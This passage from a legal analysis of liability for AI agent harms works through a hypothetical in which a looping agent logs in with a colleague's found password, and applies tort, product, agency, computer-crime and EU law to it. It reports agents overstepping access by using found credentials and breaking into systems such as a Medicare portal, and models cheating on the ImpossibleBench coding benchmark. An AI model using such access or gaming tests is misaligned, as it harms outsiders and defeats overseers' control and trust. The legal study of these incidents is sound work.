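A court may be able to tell from the log whether a cap on attempts would have prevented the harm. A cap of 100 would have prevented a login on attempt 400 but not one on attempt 60. For an option to abort or a better prompt, the supplier would need to know how often the precaution works. In ImpossibleBench, the abort option prevented about 83% of GPT-5's cheating on software repairs, so it would probably have prevented any one case. A stricter prompt prevented only 18%, so a claimant relying on that figure would lose, even though better prompts would have prevented some of the harm.

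The missing precaution must generally more than halve the rate of harm. This usually favors prompt authors over harness designers, but not always. Anthropic's clearer wording prevented 54% of Opus 4.6's cheating, just enough to pass the test. A note forbidding access to the real website stopped Opus 4.7 every time.

These calculations assume that the precaution never turns an honest run into a dishonest one. Judges may also be reluctant to decide a case on rates from someone else's experiment. Rerunning the actual transcript with the precaution added would be better evidence, but the supplier would probably need the defendants' help to do it.

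### Whether the agent's choice breaks the link

A defendant who caused a harm may still not be liable if the cause is too remote. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. Open Casebook, a legal textbook, explains that the Restatement calls this "scope of liability" because the older term, "proximate cause", wrongly suggests that only the nearest cause matters.

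In English law, a defendant is liable in negligence only for damage of a kind that a reasonable person should have foreseen. The leading authority is *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), an Australian appeal known as *The Wagon Mound*. A ship's crew carelessly spilled furnace oil in a harbor. Some of it congealed on a dock's slipways, which was a foreseeable nuisance. The rest caught fire and caused far more damage. The Privy Council ruled that the shipping company wasn't liable in negligence for the fire, because the trial judge had found that the company couldn't reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water.

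In the password case, a large computing bill is foreseeable, like the oil on the slipways, and the harness designer would argue that the spoiled food is unforeseeable, like the fire. Much depends on how the court describes the harm. Abungu observes that claimants describe a risk in general terms, while defendants describe the exact chain of events. "An agent spoils food while looking for a sales report" sounds unforeseeable, but "a stuck agent gets into an account it shouldn't use and damages something there" doesn't. The second description fits the law's logic better, because that risk is the reason for having a cap. It still wouldn't cover a car crash by a supplier's employee driving to the cold store that night.

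The designer's other argument is that the agent's choice to use the password was an intervening act. The closest precedent is *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co Ltd* (1970). In 1962, three officers took a group of young offenders to an island on a training exercise and went to bed instead of watching them. Seven escaped, took a yacht and damaged another one. The House of Lords ruled that the Home Office, which employed the officers, could be liable to the second yacht's owner.

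Lord Reid stressed that the claim was about the officers' own carelessness and didn't make them answerable for the trainees' acts as such. Those acts didn't break the chain of causation, because taking a boat was just what these trainees were likely to do. All of them had criminal records, and five had escaped before. Under Lord Reid's test, a later human act breaks the chain unless it was "something very likely to happen", so a mere foreseeable possibility isn't enough. He gave the example of buying a lottery ticket, where winning is foreseeable but isn't the probable result.

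In *Lamb v Camden LBC* (1981), the trial judge used this test to rule against a homeowner. The council had damaged the homeowner's house, and while it stood empty, squatters did nearly £30,000 of further damage. The judge found the squatters' damage too remote, and the Court of Appeal agreed that the council didn't have to pay for it.

The harness designer can rely on these cases. The agent had a one-in-a-thousand chance of using an exploit on any one attempt, which is much closer to the chance of a lottery win than to the chance of a trainee taking a boat. The model could also have kept reporting that the account lacked access, as it had done for hours.

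An exploit may be unlikely on any single attempt, but the loop keeps trying until an attempt succeeds, and on an impossible task only an exploit can succeed. A designer who builds a loop to find routes that nobody thought of should expect it to find one.

The designer can reasonably reply that if "some unexpected route" were enough, they would be liable for almost anything the agent did, however bizarre, and foreseeability would no longer limit liability. The Privy Council warned against judging by hindsight in *The Wagon Mound*: "After the event even a fool is wise." The claim is therefore strongest when agents are already known to take that kind of route. By the summer of 2026, developers had described several agents that got stuck and used logins they came across. A court could fairly treat the use of a found password as likely, while excusing a designer whose agent did something unprecedented.

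Lord Reid's test also separates the worker from the designer, because an exploit like this login was unlikely in the worker's one job but close to inevitable across all the jobs the designer's harness runs. The worker had no reason to think the job impossible. If one job in a hundred is impossible, the chance that this one would end in an exploit was about 0.6%. A designer whose harness runs 10,000 such jobs a year should expect about 63 exploits.

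American courts set a lower bar. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) quote section 34 of the Restatement, which applies the same risk standard whether the other cause is "a force of nature or an independent act". A court therefore wouldn't have to decide whether an agent's choice is more like a person's act or a storm. The Colorado Supreme Court (2024) describes a similar rule for people when summarising a lower court's ruling about a man who had come to a taxi driver's aid. Under that rule, even a crime doesn't break the chain of causation if it was foreseeable and the harm was within the scope of the foreseeable risks.

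*Operational Agency* (2026) takes this further, arguing that when a developer builds a risky AI, the AI's harmful act is that risk coming about. This is persuasive when the risk was known and someone carelessly failed to reduce it, but the danger of the system alone doesn't prove carelessness. Treating the agent as an independent wrongdoer would also create a practical problem. The yacht's owner could in theory have sued the trainees, but if an agent's choice broke the chain of causation, the supplier would have nobody to sue for the harm.

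A human's act is more likely to break the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that a developer could escape liability if a user had deliberately defeated the model's safeguards. The developer would have to identify the user and prove that they did this, and perhaps also that the safeguards were adequate. Nobody deliberately defeated safeguards in the password case.

### Dividing the loss

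*Carroll Towing* also shows how a court can divide a loss according to which part each fault caused. The barge's owner recovered in full for the collision damage, which an attendant couldn't have prevented. It bore one third of the damage from the sinking and recovered a third from each of the two companies responsible for the breakaway.

Suppose the supplier carelessly had no temperature alarm, and an alarm would have saved $120,000 of the $200,000 of stock. If the court held both the harness designer and the model developer liable and used Hand's method, the supplier would recover in full the $80,000 that an alarm would not have saved. The supplier, designer and developer would share the other $120,000 equally, so the supplier would bear $40,000 of the loss. Courts today more often divide a loss by degree of fault than equally, but separating avoidable from unavoidable damage is still useful.

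### The model developer as a supplier of parts

The model developer can argue that its model stopped correctly and the harness kept restarting it. Product law has a rule for suppliers in this position, and a factory accident shows how well that rule applies to them.

In 1996, a press crushed McArthur Davis's hand in a Tennessee microwave-oven factory. Komatsu had supplied the presses, each with a "light curtain" that shut down the line if anything broke an infrared beam. Another company, Orii, had designed the layout to the factory owner's specifications. A robot stood in the last press's beam, so the line could run only with that light curtain switched off.

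In *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation, et al* (2001), the Tennessee Supreme Court adopted section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. Under this rule, a component supplier is liable if the component itself is defective and the defect causes the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in building the component into a larger product and the combination made that product defective. Otherwise, it isn't liable for what the assembler did with a sound part. The court was answering a question from a federal court and didn't decide whether Komatsu had to pay.

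A harness that treats every honest stop as unfinished work is much like a layout that needs the light curtain switched off. The reason for the rule also applies to model developers. Without the rule, component makers would have to hire experts to check every customer's machine, and a model developer would have to inspect thousands of harnesses it had no part in designing.

The supplier can reply that the model itself may be defective. Opus 4.6 had used another person's login inside Anthropic with no mention of a restart, and Mythos 5 behaved far worse than other models in the same harness. A press with a working light curtain is safe until someone switches the curtain off, but a model that readily uses other people's passwords is dangerous in any harness that lets it find them.

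Or the developer may have helped to build the loop. According to the Restatement's commentary, designing a part specifically for the finished product or playing a large role in choosing the part can count as substantial participation, but giving technical advice alone doesn't. So OpenAI's public guide to writing goals probably wouldn't be enough by itself, but tuning a model for one customer's loop might be. A developer that sells its own harness, as both OpenAI and Anthropic do, has built the whole product and can't use the rule for that product.

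Knowing how a customer plans to use a part doesn't by itself make the supplier liable. In one of the cases the Tennessee court relied on, a worker fell into a pit that an employer had left around a furnace. The furnace maker knew about the employer's installation plans but hadn't designed them, and it wasn't liable. A model developer could make the same argument about customers who run its model in loops. But nobody claimed that the furnace heated or stored metal badly. Developers train models to work in loops, so bad behavior in a loop looks more like a defect in the model itself. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* would still put responsibility on the harness, because it can reject whatever the model returns. But a harness that could reliably spot every bad reply would need almost as much judgment as the model, which is too much to expect of most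 designers.

### Treating the agent like an employee

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job. If the office worker was careless, the supplier would therefore normally seek compensation from the worker's company, which has more money. It is harder to decide whether the company should also be liable for the agent's actions as though the agent were an employee.

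The login fits the rule quite well. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an employee acts outside the job when pursuing an independent course of conduct that isn't meant to serve the employer at all. The agent used the password to get the report it had been told to get. Ramakrishnan contrasts this with an agent that is sent to buy party supplies and defrauds a stranger along the way for unrelated reasons. An employer probably wouldn't be liable for that fraud.

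Vicarious liability might also help the supplier recover the $30,000. If the law treated the login as the agent's deliberate wrong, the supplier might not need to rely on a duty to prevent careless financial loss. Ramakrishnan accepts this advantage but finds the approach unsatisfactory overall. A court would have to decide what counts as carelessness by a model. It could compare a diagnostic model with human doctors, but that comparison would no longer help once most doctors use the model. For a general-purpose agent, there may be no sensible comparison.

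The approach can also let a careless developer avoid liability. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a model tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible because its developer gave it an unreliable database. The model may have behaved reasonably given the information it had, in which case the developer would not be liable for the model's conduct. Liability should depend instead on the developer having supplied bad information.

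Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, offer a way to avoid some of these problems. They argue that AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so rules that depend on intention could leave people free to do harm through AI. They would have the law presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its acts, and hold the people who design and use it to objective standards such as reasonable care. Using an AI agent in place of a human one shouldn't reduce the care anyone owes. The worker's company couldn't escape liability by saying it didn't know about the login if that excuse would fail had it sent a human assistant to fetch the report.

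Ramakrishnan disputes the premise and argues that an agent which pursues means to its goals has intentions in the sense the law needs, whether or not it is conscious. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, take a middle position, proposing a list of factors for deciding when to treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the AI a legal person. All of these proposals would make people or companies pay, so the dispute matters less to the supplier than it seems.

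Ayres and Balkin argue that the law often requires proof of a guilty mind to protect human liberty, and that a program has no liberty to protect. A more fundamental objection is that a person, not the program, would pay damages or go to prison. Their worked examples are defamation and copyright, where the usual result is damages. Applied to crime, the same reasoning could convict an office worker of hacking for giving an agent a careless instruction.

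They also don't settle who the principal is when several companies are involved. They write that each party's duty depends on its role in producing the system, which is sensible but lets the supplier's three defendants blame one another.

### When a prompt could become a crime

Computer-crime laws are much narrower than negligence. The main offence under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or exceeds the access allowed, and obtains information. Section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers a person who makes a computer do something in order to gain access to a program or data, knowing at the time that the access is unauthorised.

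When the office worker typed "keep trying until the report downloads", the site had not yet refused, and the worker had no idea that getting the report would need anyone's permission. Hours later, the agent used the password while the worker was asleep. The worker neither intended that access nor knew about it, so neither offense applies.

The worker's position would be different if they had seen the refusal before typing the same sentence. They would then have been asking for data that the site had already refused to give this account. Under section 1, a prosecutor wouldn't need to show that the worker had the colleague's account in mind, because the intention needn't concern any particular computer or data. But the worker might have taken the refusal for a temporary fault, or expected the supplier to grant access by morning. The prosecutor would have to rule out both possibilities beyond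 reasonable doubt.

Using an agent doesn't protect someone who has a guilty mind. American federal law punishes a person who wilfully causes a criminal act as if they had done it themselves. Someone who told an agent to log in with any password it could find would therefore be unlikely to avoid the statute.

The harness designer is less likely to be convicted of a crime than to be found negligent. Expecting about 63 exploits a year from 10,000 jobs is strong evidence of carelessness, but it isn't an intention to enter the supplier's system. Both statutes have offences for reckless damage, but recklessness about whether an agent will break in isn't enough for either. The American one still requires intentional unauthorised access, and the British one requires the person to know that the act is unauthorised.

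The supplier may therefore be unable to recover its $30,000. Negligence law usually doesn't cover this kind of loss. The American computer-crime statute also lets victims sue, and it covers the cost of investigating a break-in, usually once losses reach $5,000 in a year. But victims have to prove the same intentional access, and the statute expressly rules out claims for negligently designed software. Ramakrishnan's proposed duty would close this gap by using the statute's idea of wrongful access but requiring proof only that the developer was careless.

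A person can't always avoid guilt by choosing not to know. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed the idea from criminal law, the US Supreme Court described wilful blindness as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. Neither carelessness nor recklessness is enough. A designer who suspects that the agents are using stolen passwords, and switches off the logs to avoid finding out, may well be wilfully blind. A designer who never thought to read the logs, or who switched off a monitor for an honest but unwise technical reason, would not be.

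The worker is more likely to be convicted for continuing after a warning. Suppose the agent messages the worker that it has found a colleague's password and can use it to get the report, and the worker replies "keep trying". A jury could easily treat that reply as permission to use the password, given by someone who knew the colleague hadn't agreed. The same would be true if the worker read in the log that the agent had used the password on Monday, then started the same job again on Tuesday.

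But the warning has to concern the act in question. OpenAI's June alert was about agents scanning the company's own network, so it is much better evidence of carelessness than of an intention to enter another company's systems two weeks later.

The worker's liability is less clear if they read the midnight message and go back to sleep. They started the loop innocently and have typed nothing since. In *R v Miller* (1983), a man fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and moved to another room without doing anything about it. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had created the danger and failed to act once he knew of it. A prosecutor could argue that a running loop is the same kind of danger and that the worker needed only to stop it. But liability under the Computer Misuse Act depends on what a person knew when they made the computer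 act, and a court might decide that the worker did that only when they pressed enter, before they read the message.

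## Statutes and court decisions on who answers for an autonomous system

In the password case, the harness designer's simplest defence is that the agent decided by itself to use the colleague's login. A California statute bars that defence. Other legislatures and courts have begun to settle who is responsible for what an AI system does, but most of the court rulings are preliminary. Europe's new liability rules would not help most of the organisations that agents broke into in 2026.

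### California bars one defense

California's governor approved *Assembly Bill No. 316* in October 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which the bill created, anyone sued over harm from an AI that they "developed, modified, or used" may not assert that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The wording is broad enough to cover the model developer, the harness designer and the office worker. The section does not give the supplier a claim against the model itself.

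Defendants keep their other defenses and can present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity". The harness designer could argue that a cap wouldn't have prevented this login, or that the colleague was careless with the password.

The line between the permitted and forbidden arguments isn't sharp. The section leaves causation open, including whether an intervening act broke the causal link, but arguing that "the agent's own choice broke the link" is very close to arguing that "the agent did it autonomously". The most natural reading is that the designer may argue about how predictable the agent's choice was, but may not treat that choice as someone else's act.

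TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that *AB 316* would exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The Senate amended the bill on September 2, 2025 to clarify which defenses and evidence remain available, according to a later legislative analysis.

The practical effect is probably small. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316* (2025), found no example of a defendant who had won with the forbidden argument, and it stresses that claimants must still prove every element of their case. The supplier would therefore find it just as hard to recover the $30,000 it spent investigating the break-in. Connecticut has a narrower law of the same kind. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that since October 1, 2026, employers there can't use AI as a defense to discrimination claims.

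### Europe treats software as a product

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) requires manufacturers to compensate the victims it covers for harm caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer took reasonable care. The directive counts software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet.

Member states must write the new directive into national law by December 9, 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). It applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after that date, according to the European Parliament's summary. The developers in the 2026 incidents had released their models earlier or never released them, so the new rules do not cover those cases. The 1985 directive still governs older products, but it left some doubt about whether software is a product. An older agent can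 come under the new rules if a later update substantially modifies it.

A company that sells a harness with a model inside, as Cursor does, is the manufacturer of the whole agent. The model developer is the manufacturer of a component, and it is also liable if the model made the agent defective. The victim can then claim the full amount from either company. The developer is not liable if it proves that the defect lay in the harness's design or in the harness designer's instructions, for example if the harness rejects every honest attempt by the agent to stop. The American rule for suppliers of parts is similar.

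Someone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it, or puts it into commercial service, counts as its manufacturer. A consultant who removes the approval step from a coding agent and sells the agent to run unattended overnight would probably qualify if the original company had not foreseen that use in its risk assessment. A customer who switches on a mode the company already offers probably wouldn't.

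The office worker isn't liable under the directive, because typing a goal doesn't make someone a manufacturer. Volunteers who give away open-source software outside any business aren't liable either, which probably protects many contributors to a project like OpenClaw. But a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

### Who can claim under the directive

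Only individuals can claim, either directly or through someone who has taken over their claim, such as an insurer. A company that an agent broke into can't use the directive for its own losses. The directive also limits the kinds of damage, as these examples show if we leave aside where and when they happened:

| Victim | Could they claim? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No | It is a company |
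| A sole trader whose rental bookings an agent deleted | No | The trader used the data for work |
| The person whose data Opus 4.6 read | No | A loss of privacy alone doesn't count |
| The gym member who lost a waitlist place | No | The directive doesn't cover this kind of loss |
| The supplier whose frozen food spoiled | No | It is a company |
| A shopper who fell ill after eating that food | Yes | Illness is a personal injury |
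| A person whose family photos an agent deleted | Yes, unless they could restore them for free | The photos were private data |

The shopper would have a much easier case than the supplier has under ordinary negligence law. If the shopper showed that the claim was plausible, a court could order the harness designer to disclose relevant evidence. If the designer refused, the court would presume that the agent was defective. If the technology still made proof excessively difficult, the court would presume a defect, or its link to the illness, once the shopper showed that it was likely. The designer could try to rebut each presumption, but the shopper wouldn't have to explain how the model worked.

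Several common defenses would also fail. The directive's preamble states that a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behavior remains liable when that behavior causes harm. Warnings alone don't make a defective product safe, so Anthropic couldn't defend itself just by pointing out that it had described Opus 4.6 as "overly agentic". A contract can't limit what the company owes the injured person. Another party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce that amount either, although the shopper's own carelessness can.

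A manufacturer still has some protection. Releasing a better product doesn't by itself prove that the earlier one was defective, so the shopper couldn't win merely by showing that Mythos 5.1 behaves better than Mythos 5. In most cases a manufacturer also escapes liability if the best scientific knowledge available couldn't have revealed the defect. After the published incidents of 2026, a company whose agent used a password it found would struggle to use that defense.

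The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped more of the actual victims because companies as well as individuals could have used it. It would have made it easier to obtain evidence from companies and to prove causation in claims based on fault. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. Hugging Face would therefore have to rely on the ordinary law of whichever country heard its claim.

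### Duties along the supply chain

The EU's AI Act sets duties that apply before anything goes wrong and lets regulators impose fines, but it gives victims no right to compensation. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, unless the use is purely personal. By these definitions, Anthropic is the provider of a model, Cursor is the provider of a system, PocketOS is a deployer, and Bird, who wanted a place in a gym class, is neither a provider nor a deployer. The law firm FKKS notes that legislators didn't write the Act with agents specifically in mind.

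The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their providers must manage risks and design the system to keep logs and allow human oversight. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep the logs.

A deployer takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. It also takes them on if it changes an ordinary system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk, for example by telling a general office agent to reject job applicants. Fetching a sales report, repairing code and booking a class are not normally high-risk uses, so these rules wouldn't have covered most of the 2026 incidents.

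The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2, 2026. Developers must give technical documentation to companies that build on their models. Those with the most capable models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The high-risk rules were originally due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* confirms that the high-risk rules have not yet taken effect.

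The AI Act can still help an injured person indirectly. Under the liability directive, a court presumes a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm that person suffered. The directive gives the example of a product that doesn't keep logs the law requires.

The United States has no general federal law on AI liability. According to Axios, the main AI-specific federal law so far concerns intimate images published without consent. One Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers under a federal version of product liability. Another, the RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would instead shield developers from some lawsuits over professional use of their systems if they published enough technical information. Neither appears close to becoming law, so liability still depends mostly on state law and the courts.

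### Four court cases at different stages

Only one of the following cases has produced a finding of liability, although many news reports describe early rulings as if a court had held the company responsible. A judge who refuses to dismiss a claim has usually assumed that the claimant's version of the facts is true and decided only that it would amount to a valid claim. A preliminary injunction is also provisional, because it controls what the parties do while the case continues.

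| Case | Question | Stage | Finding of liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Does an airline answer for its chatbot's statements? | Decided in February 2024 | Yes |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | Can a software vendor be liable as an employer's agent? | Dispute over group claims, with a hearing on March 9, 2027 | No |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Is a chatbot app a product? | Parties agreed to settle in January 2026 | No |
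| *Amazon v. Perplexity* | Who "accesses" a website when an agent shops there? | Back in the trial court | No |

In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that customers could buy a full-fare ticket to a funeral and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay because its policy required customers to claim the discount before flying. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cites the airline's defense as an attempt to blame the AI. The tribunal took the airline to be treating the chatbot as a "separate legal entity", rejected that idea, and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02 in damages and fees.

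The result is sensible but limited. Other courts don't have to follow the decision, which came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Air Canada also owed Moffatt a duty because Moffatt was a customer relying on its website. The frozen-food supplier had no such relationship with the harness designer.

#### A vendor as an employer's agent

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, who applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring software, alleges that its screening tools discriminated against applicants. In 2024 the judge let the claims go ahead on the theory that Workday was acting as the employers' agent. "Agent" here has its older legal meaning of a person or company that acts on another's behalf, and the alleged agent is Workday, not its software.

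Agency law usually makes the employer liable for what its agent does. In this case, the agent itself may be liable, because federal discrimination laws expressly cover an employer's agents. The theory is less useful elsewhere because neither negligence law nor the computer-crime statutes have a similar provision that would cover the supplier in the password case.

In June 2026, the judge again refused to dismiss claims against Workday, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. The parties now dispute whether applicants can sue together. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the court preliminarily approved a group age-discrimination claim in May 2025, and more than 15,000 people have joined. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up that group and to reject other proposed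 groups that could include millions of applicants.

Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that two companies built the three disputed features and that each customer switches them on and configures them. A model developer could make much the same argument about the companies that build harnesses. Workday's argument may show that applicants' experiences differed too much for one group claim without showing that Workday had no responsibility for any of them.

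FKKS suggests that courts may ask similar agency questions about AI agents and the people who deploy them. One concerns ratification, under which a company that knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorised act can become responsible for it afterwards. If a manager at the office worker's company learned on Tuesday how the agent had obtained the sales report and kept using the report, the supplier could argue that the company had ratified the login. A court would first have to accept that this rule can apply to software.

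#### An app as a product

Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with its chatbots for months, died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for those about the ideas its chatbots expressed.

The judge also let claims proceed against Google, partly on the theory that it had supplied a component and substantially participated in integrating it. The Tennessee court applied the same kind of rule to the maker of the factory presses, and a claimant might use it to hold a developer liable when its model runs in someone else's harness. But because the case settled, no jury decided whether the app was defective or whether Google had participated enough to be liable.

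#### An agent with the user's permission

*Amazon v. Perplexity* is the closest of the four to the password case. Perplexity's Comet browser has an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Amazon had told Perplexity that its agents weren't welcome. In March 2026, a trial judge barred Perplexity from using the assistant on Amazon while the case continued, finding that Amazon would probably win under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law.

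On August 4, a federal appeals court lifted that injunction. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), Judge Milan Smith reasoned that the statute applies to a person who accesses a computer, and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity's servers never connected to Amazon's. The court therefore concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the assistant's help, and that Perplexity probably doesn't access it. The court also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers guilty of helping to commit a federal crime.

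The decision depends on the assistant running on the user's own machine. Many agents run in the cloud, where the harness company's servers connect to the website directly, and such a company would have a much weaker defense. The court also left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, including negligence or similar wrongs.

Under this reasoning, the computer-crime statute might not apply to anyone in the password case. The agent can't break the statute because it is a tool. If it ran on the office worker's computer, the harness designer may not have accessed the supplier's site. The worker would have accessed it, but without the intention that the statute requires. The decision therefore makes the statute a poor remedy for accidental break-ins, so negligence claims matter more.

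The appeals court left its ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon has since amended its complaint and now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Amazon has also blocked Meta's agent, Muse, with a message that unauthorised agents violate terms its customers have accepted. If the contract argument succeeds, the user may be the one who breached Amazon's terms, even when a company's agent did the shopping.

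### How authorities responded to the 2026 incidents

Courts have to wait until a victim sues, and a victim first has to know about the harm. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal and opened public and non-public files, as Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. OpenAI didn't tell the government until September. VicNews' *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?* (2026) attributes the widespread shock partly to the fact that Medicare manages health data for more than 27 million people. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

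The Australian government considered a law-enforcement response but has since mostly planned future rules. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that new laws from 2027 may require AI companies to report breaches. By November, Information Age was reporting plans for a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties". White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had earlier apologised to a parliamentary committee and described new internal safeguards. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on liability.

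Victims can't sue over harm they don't know about or can't trace, a problem that a reporting duty would fix and better liability rules can't. Anthropic's models had also broken into organisations that hadn't noticed, and the Philadelphia police waited two months to learn where a false tip had come from. But early notice from a company may not be enough. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays in Canberra too.

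American authorities have mostly been gathering evidence. Axios reported that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that they are considering action under existing privacy, consumer-protection or computer-crime laws. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CBS News, the Commission wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A subpoena doesn't mean that the Commission has found a violation.

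Of the four parties, the Commission could more readily act against a developer or harness designer that promised customers safeguards it didn't provide. It is less clear that the Commission's powers would help Hugging Face, which was harmed by OpenAI's internal research and not by a misleading promise about a product.

### Strict liability or liability for carelessness

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its activity or product causes even if it was careful. The difference from negligence is easiest to see with the invented figures for the harness designer's precautions. Suppose the designer runs 10,000 jobs a year:

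| Precautions | Expected harm to outsiders each year |
|---|---|
| None | $126,000 |
| Cap of 100 attempts | $19,000 |
| Cap and careful exit | $2,000 |

If courts judge negligence accurately, both negligence law and strict liability give the designer a good reason to add the cap and the careful exit. Strict liability also makes the designer pay the $2,000 that remains after these precautions, which negligence law leaves outsiders to bear. The argument for making the designer pay is fairness, since the outsiders gain nothing from the jobs.

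Strict liability can also change which jobs are worth running. Even with both precautions, each job causes an average of 20 cents of harm, so a job worth only 10 cents to the customer does more harm than good. A designer who faces only negligence claims has no financial reason to turn that job down.

Strict liability also gives designers a reason to develop precautions that don't exist yet. If only the clumsy exit is available, a designer with a cap isn't careless to leave that exit out, and could ignore the remaining $19,000 of harm under negligence law. Under strict liability, developing the careful exit would save the designer about $17,000 a year in compensation, at a cost of about $4,000 in jobs that stop too early.

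One argument against strict liability is that it could stop useful work by making companies pay for every accident when they earn only part of the benefit. If an agent helps a hospital find a better treatment, for example, patients gain much more than the harness designer earns. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Calo thinks negligence claims can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as they have in computer security.

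A strict liability rule also has to specify who pays. If the model developer always paid, a harness designer might have less reason to add a stopping condition, and if the harness designer always paid, the developer might have less reason to train a model that stops. The companies could try to shift the cost between themselves by contract, but small developers might not be able to pay or buy insurance. Holding the office worker strictly liable would be the worst option because the worker controls very little of the risk.

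Difficulty of proof, a common reason given for abandoning negligence, isn't always decisive. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, points out that a court can infer fault without examining a driverless car's software when the car runs a red light. A court might similarly infer fault when an agent logs in with someone else's password. But running a red light doesn't show whether the model or the harness was at fault. Lior would often place the main responsibility on the leading AI developers and give deployers a share when their choices contributed to the harm.

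The European directive is a compromise. Its preamble calls liability without fault the only adequate way to share the risks of modern technology fairly, but victims still have to prove a defect. A court deciding what safety people are entitled to expect may well ask whether the agent should have had a cap or an exit, which is close to the question in a negligence case. The directive may help victims most through access to evidence and its presumptions, and legislators could add both to negligence law without making anyone pay for unavoidable accidents.

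That approach seems better for ordinary agents, whose risks depend heavily on choices made by several companies. The case for strict liability is much stronger for hacking tests that use powerful models without their usual filters. American law already imposes strict liability for some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, because a serious risk remains even when everyone is careful. OpenAI's July test was dangerous in a similar way. The few organisations that run such tests choose the targets and the safeguards, and strangers like Hugging Face have no say in either. Making the tester pay for any escape would give it a reason to check the isolation again before starting, and would spare the victim from proving which precaution the tester should have taken.

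## Whether the model can share the blame, and how blame can be divided

Strict liability can make a company pay without anyone deciding who was to blame. But victims often want to know who was to blame, and a company needs some idea of what went wrong before it can change anything. According to an old argument, nobody may be to blame when a learning machine does harm. Its first examples were elevators and robot pets, but the office worker's harness designer would say something similar about the password login.

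### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that a person can be held responsible only if they know the relevant facts, can decide freely, and have other actions to choose from. With ordinary machines, somebody usually meets these conditions. The manual describes how the machine behaves, so an operator who follows it has control and accepts responsibility. If the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible.

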